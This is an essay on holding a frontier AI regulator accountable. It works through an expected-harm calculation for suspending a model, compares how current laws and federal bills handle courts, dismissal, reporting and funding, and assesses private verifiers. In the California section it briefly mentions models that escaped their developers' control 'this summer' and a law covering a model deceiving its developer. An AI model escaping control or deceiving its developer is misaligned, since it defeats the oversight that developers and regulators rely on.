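Suppose there is a 12% chance that the suspension would be wrongful, and that a wrongful suspension would do 10 units of harm. Waiting for the court avoids an expected harm of 12% × 10 = 1.2 units. Suppose also that the harm the regulator fears would be 1,000 units, and that suspending the model would prevent it. Waiting is then the worse choice if the chance of that harm during the wait exceeds 1.2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.12%.

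The answer moves a long way with the estimates:

| Estimates | Chance that the suspension is wrongful | Cost of a wrongful suspension | Cost of the harm | Waiting is worse if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.12% |
| A smaller harm | 12% | 10 | 100 | 1.2% |
| A costlier suspension | 12% | 50 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| A worried regulator's | 5% | 5 | 10,000 | 0.0025% |
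| An annoyed developer's | 40% | 50 | 100 | 20% |

The regulator and the developer could accept the same formula and still get results that differ by a factor of 8,000. Much of the dispute over who should prevail is about who supplies the numbers that go into it. At present, the official who wants to issue the order usually supplies most of them.

It would be better to divide the job of weighing a suspension. Elected representatives should decide how bad a harm is compared with a lost month of sales, because that is a question of values, and ideally they should decide it before any particular company is involved. The developer knows most about what a suspension would cost, though it has a reason to exaggerate. The regulator's testers are best placed to estimate the chance of harm, and an auditor can check how accurate their forecasts of more common events have been.

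The chance that an order is wrongful could be estimated from past orders, but only slowly. If reviewers had found three of the last 25 orders wrongful, the estimate would be 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, which would put the break-even point between about 0.03% and 0.3%. A regulator that issued one such order a year would need 25 years to get even this rough an estimate.

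The court's speed also matters. If the chance of harm rises by 0.01 percentage points each day the model stays available, it reaches 0.12% after 12 days. With the original numbers, the regulator should wait for a court that can rule in five days but not for one that needs a month. The regulator could also suspend the model first and have a judge review the order soon afterwards. If a quick ruling reduced the damage done by a wrongful suspension from 10 units to 2.5, the expected damage from acting first would fall from 1.2 units to 0.3.

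The calculation assumes that judges catch every wrongful order and that suspension always works. If suspending the model prevented the harm only half the time, for instance because a rival sold a similar one, the break-even chance would double to 0.24%. The calculation also treats a wrongful suspension as a loss like any other. Someone who puts legality first would say that if the law entitles a company to a hearing before suspension, the regulator must hold one whatever the result of the calculation.

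### Different weights for different decisions

The fifth answer is to let the ranking vary with the kind of decision. Cohen and colleagues do this, with separate recommendations for making policy, enforcing it, dealing with individual citizens and running the government's own technology. A frontier AI regulator would need slightly different categories.

**Rulemaking.** A rule such as the hacking threshold applies to every developer and trades safety against cost, speed and competition. Elected leaders have their strongest claim to decide here, and they usually have time to do so openly. Courts should check that the rule stays within the statute and that the agency's reasons fit its evidence, but should not reweigh the rule's risks and benefits. Auditors should review the rule after a year or two, in case its test is out of date.

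Decisions about a single model create the greatest opportunity for favours and revenge, so the constitutional perspective deserves the most weight. The company should see as much of the evidence as it safely can and be able to challenge the decision in court. Politicians should influence the outcome mainly through general policies announced in advance. But a single model can matter to a whole country, and voters might want their president to have a say. The president could do so through a published order that gives reasons, similar to the British Treasury's power over interest rates.

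**Emergency orders.** The regulator should be able to act first if serious harm could occur before a court can rule. The order should expire quickly, a court should be able to review it within days, and a legislative committee should see the evidence immediately. The calculation supports this for severe and imminent harms. According to Lawfare, this summer's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ended through informal negotiations, and neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thinks this improvised approach is working.

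The learning perspective matters most in routine supervision. Not every question a supervisor asks should lead to a lawsuit, and ministers should stay out of conversations about a particular company. Other specialists should regularly review the supervisors' work, and elected representatives should control the supervisors' budget and the scope of their job. Courts become important when a supervisor's advice turns into a threat.

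Friedrich held that officials should answer for inaction, but this is hard to enforce through the courts because hardly anyone can sue a regulator for being too lenient. A statute can help by setting a deadline for the regulator to decide whether to act on a serious warning and requiring written reasons if it declines. Auditors also have to look for missed dangers, and testers need a protected way to tell a committee that their superiors have ignored one.

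Officials could abuse a system like this by choosing the category that brings the least scrutiny. A regulator that wanted to avoid public comment could impose the same condition on six developers one at a time and call it six separate decisions. It could also renew an emergency order indefinitely. The statute should therefore define each category by what the decision does, and could provide, for example, that an emergency order lasting more than 60 days must meet the requirements for an ordinary one. Whether the regulator has used the right category is a question of law, so courts would still have to decide it, even under a ranking that gives them little say over most decisions.

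## How current laws and bills weight the three channels

Lawmakers mostly decide whether courts, auditors or elected leaders should have final authority over a regulator by specifying who appoints its head, which of its decisions a company can challenge, what it must report and who funds it. They rarely state the choice directly.

The table compares these clauses in three laws and three federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act's row uses its July 2026 text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but does not cover most of these clauses. A dash marks a point that the July text or the paper leaves open.

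| Law or bill | Status | Who appoints and can dismiss the regulator | What courts can review | What the regulator must report | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission appoints and can replace the head of its AI Office | Binding decisions, including the size of fines | An evaluation of the Office by August 2028, to the European Parliament and governments | EU budget |
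| California's SB 53 | Law | The governor appoints the emergency services director, with the state senate's consent, and can dismiss them; voters elect the attorney general | Penalties, which only a court can impose | Incidents, yearly from 2027, to the legislature and governor | State budget |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | The governor appoints the financial superintendent, with the state senate's consent, and can remove them | Penalties and the office's rules | A yearly report | Charges on large developers |
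| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The Commerce Secretary appoints; dismissal — | Final emergency orders; other decisions — | Incidents, yearly from 2028, to Congress and the president | Fees for registration; the rest — |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | — | — | — | — |

General rules of federal law would fill some of these gaps. Whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts review an agency's final decisions unless Congress provides otherwise. An agency would therefore still be subject to elected control and ordinary judicial review if its bill mentioned neither dismissal nor the courts. The default rules for performance measures are much weaker, because the Commerce Department's goals need not mention a new AI office, which would also have to compete with the rest of the department for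 money.

### What the states have chosen

In California, developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue them for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore gets a court hearing before it pays anything, whereas the European Commission can fine a company first and defend the fine in court later. The governor cannot dismiss the attorney general, who answers directly to voters.

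California's yearly incident reports may reveal little about near misses. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most of this summer's escapes would not qualify on that ground, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an early draft of the federal bill did not require actual harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't either, so incident figures collected under it would be more useful to an auditor.

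Even a broad definition needs to be clear. In comments on a federal plan proposed by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed the law, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

New York's office will be able to write rules, which state courts can review. Charges on large developers will fund the office. This should make its budget less vulnerable than CAISI's, though it may hesitate to upset the few companies that fund it. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

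*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the US president, so states can still protect their regulators from dismissal if their own constitutions allow it. They can also split the power to appoint regulators. In California, the governor chooses only two of the five board members of the state's privacy agency. That arrangement would be worth considering if California adopted the proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set safety standards, require independent testing and have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide who, if anyone, gets that power.

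### The FRONTIER Act's one-line regulator

The bill that went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. The bill sets no term or qualifications for the post and does not mention dismissal.

The Under Secretary would still have substantial powers to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that assess the largest companies. Unlike most under secretaries, this one would not need the Senate's consent, so there would be no confirmation hearing.

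A developer might argue in court that the Under Secretary has so much power that the Senate must confirm the appointment. The Constitution allows Congress to let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, but a superior must supervise their work. The government could answer that the Secretary can overrule or dismiss the Under Secretary. Making the office more independent would make the appointment harder to defend.

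An earlier draft, released in June, gave CAISI more attention. A summary of that draft from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists a subtitle on definitions and the centre. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split the 269-page draft into separate bills because as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The split may explain why the FRONTIER Act has so little about the office that would carry it out.

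The July text also provides little money. Large developers would pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The bill authorises no separate funds for reading incident reports or checking the private assessors. The wording of funding clauses also matters. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package the House passed in January allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI but required at least $55 million for its parent institute's research on measuring AI. Officials could therefore comply with the CAISI clause without spending anything on the centre.

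From 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. The report would show how often companies had trouble but not how well the office responded, so it could be complete and accurate even if the Under Secretary had taken eleven months to read an urgent warning. GAO would also report every year, but on the market for private assessors: how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. A committee could still ask GAO to audit the Under Secretary, but the bill would not require regular audits.

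The bill gives courts more grounds to intervene. The Under Secretary would have to take public comment and issue three sets of rules within 180 days. A court could enforce that deadline, but the Environmental Protection Agency rules in Wagner's study took about five and a half years on average. An office with no dedicated budget might meet the deadline but explain its rules too thinly for them to survive a lawsuit.

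Another clause lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine who is covered. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to those models. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, although they may be slow to make it.

State attorneys general could check a lenient federal government. Those who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. However, a lawsuit by the US attorney general would pause their suits, and a binding resolution of the federal case would probably end them. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

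### What changed in November

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill. One of them, the Democrat Scott Peters, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. To do this, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

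This was a lot to give up for a regulator whose legal basis was a single line. LawAI, a legal research group, had opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July version went some way towards this. In a statement reposted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) expresses a similar view in its title.

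The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* also notes that the July bill dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft. An employee could still report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill would not protect them if their employer found out and fired them. A separate whistleblower bill has been waiting in another committee since May 2025. The omission also matters for oversight of the regulator, because employees may be the only people outside it who know that it has ignored a warning.

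Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. It would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte, the leading Republican sponsor, has not signed on.

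The change in the treatment of state laws strengthens accountability because California and New York could continue to enforce their own laws if a president dismissed a strict Under Secretary or the office ran out of money. However, companies would have to satisfy several regulators, which Peters wanted to avoid.

### Licences and government testers

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In October, Schiff argued that voluntary promises could not work because of "too much profit motive" and because any company that slowed down for safety could fall behind its rivals, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

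Licensing would give courts, committees and auditors more decisions to examine. A regulator that can only object to a release may clear a dangerous model by doing nothing, which leaves no decision for a court or committee to question. Under licensing, the regulator must decide on every application. Unless the bill changed the usual rules, a company could challenge a refusal or an unreasonable delay, and an auditor could compare the reasons for each approval with what happened later. Hospitals that feared a model could also challenge its approval, but they would still need standing.

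The danger is that every developer would depend on the regulator's goodwill. An official under pressure from the president could punish a critic by delaying its application for a few weeks. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That would improve on private letters and informal requests if the law set out the grounds for refusal and a deadline, so much depends on the clauses marked with dashes in the table.

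The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The major questions doctrine gives Congress a good reason to state that last power clearly.

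*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published with the outline by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, includes statements from two of the sponsors and a promise of due process. Jacobs, a Democrat, said that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, a Republican, stressed clear rules, an outside check and room for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards. A third sponsor, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking advice on the text, so clauses about the regulator's own accountability could be added.

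Government testing makes it easier to know whom to blame. If evaluators missed a dangerous model, a committee could question the people who ran the tests and those who hired them. An auditor could plant dangers and count how many the evaluators found. But evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its views, and CAISI could hardly staff several such teams on its present budget.

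Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If it became law in July 2027, those parts would start in January 2029, the month Trump's successor takes office. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, so for a year and a half the government could stop a model without having the standards and evaluators that might show whether the decision was right.

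### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private companies or non-profits, called independent verification organisations, to do much of the checking. California has already enacted two laws, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other creating a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In July the Trump administration was considering a similar idea, an industry-backed watchdog modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

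Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

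Verifiers could pay testers more than the government does, and a president could not dismiss their staff. They might also keep up with new models better than a small public office. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's plan for federal testing would work only as well as CAISI's capacity allowed, because companies could release a model if the centre missed its deadline.

But under the bill, the verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and that judgement belongs partly to elected representatives. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions because one cares more about medical research and the other about cyberattacks. The developer would choose the verifier, who would not answer to voters.

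Courts could do little about a bad assessment. The APA covers agencies, not private verifiers, so a developer could normally use it only to challenge action the Under Secretary then took. The July text provides no appeal against the verifier's findings. By contrast, a stockbroker punished by the industry's watchdog can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court.

People harmed by a model would have even less recourse against its verifier. If criminals used an approved model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the verifier for its losses. An injured patient could sue, but would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found liable. Few organisations might take the job without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but this much would remove most of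 their financial reason to look beyond what the rules require.

The main remaining sanction is losing the verifier's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model the verifier had assessed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report bad news, but it works only if somebody discovers the failure, which could take many years for rare dangers.

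The verifiers' reports and supporting material would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would have to publish a version of each report within 30 days, with secrets removed, and the Under Secretary could review those removals. The exemption would not bind Congress, so a committee could still demand the full report, but a journalist or a hospital would see only the published version.

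The Under Secretary would answer for all this work, though licensed verifiers would carry it out. If a committee asked why a dangerous model got through, the Under Secretary could say that a licensed verifier had approved it. The verifier could reply that it had used the methods the Under Secretary approved when granting the licence. Both answers might be true, which is again Bovens's problem of many hands. Counting completed assessments would not help, because the Under Secretary could report a dozen without knowing whether any was right.

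An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, shows how such audits can fail and how to fix them. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues found that ordinary auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants polluted less.

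Pollution is much easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model, so the gain for AI might be smaller. Still, the FRONTIER Act would do little to prevent the original problem. Developers would hire their own verifiers, and the July text would not stop them from replacing a strict one, though the Under Secretary's rules might. If Congress allowed it, the Under Secretary could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

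The bill would already let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If six developers each received two reports a year and one of the 12 was badly wrong, repeating three assessments at random would give a 25% chance of picking the bad one. With so few reports, the office could repeat most of them. It could then tell Congress how often the second verifier had disagreed with the first and how the office had responded.
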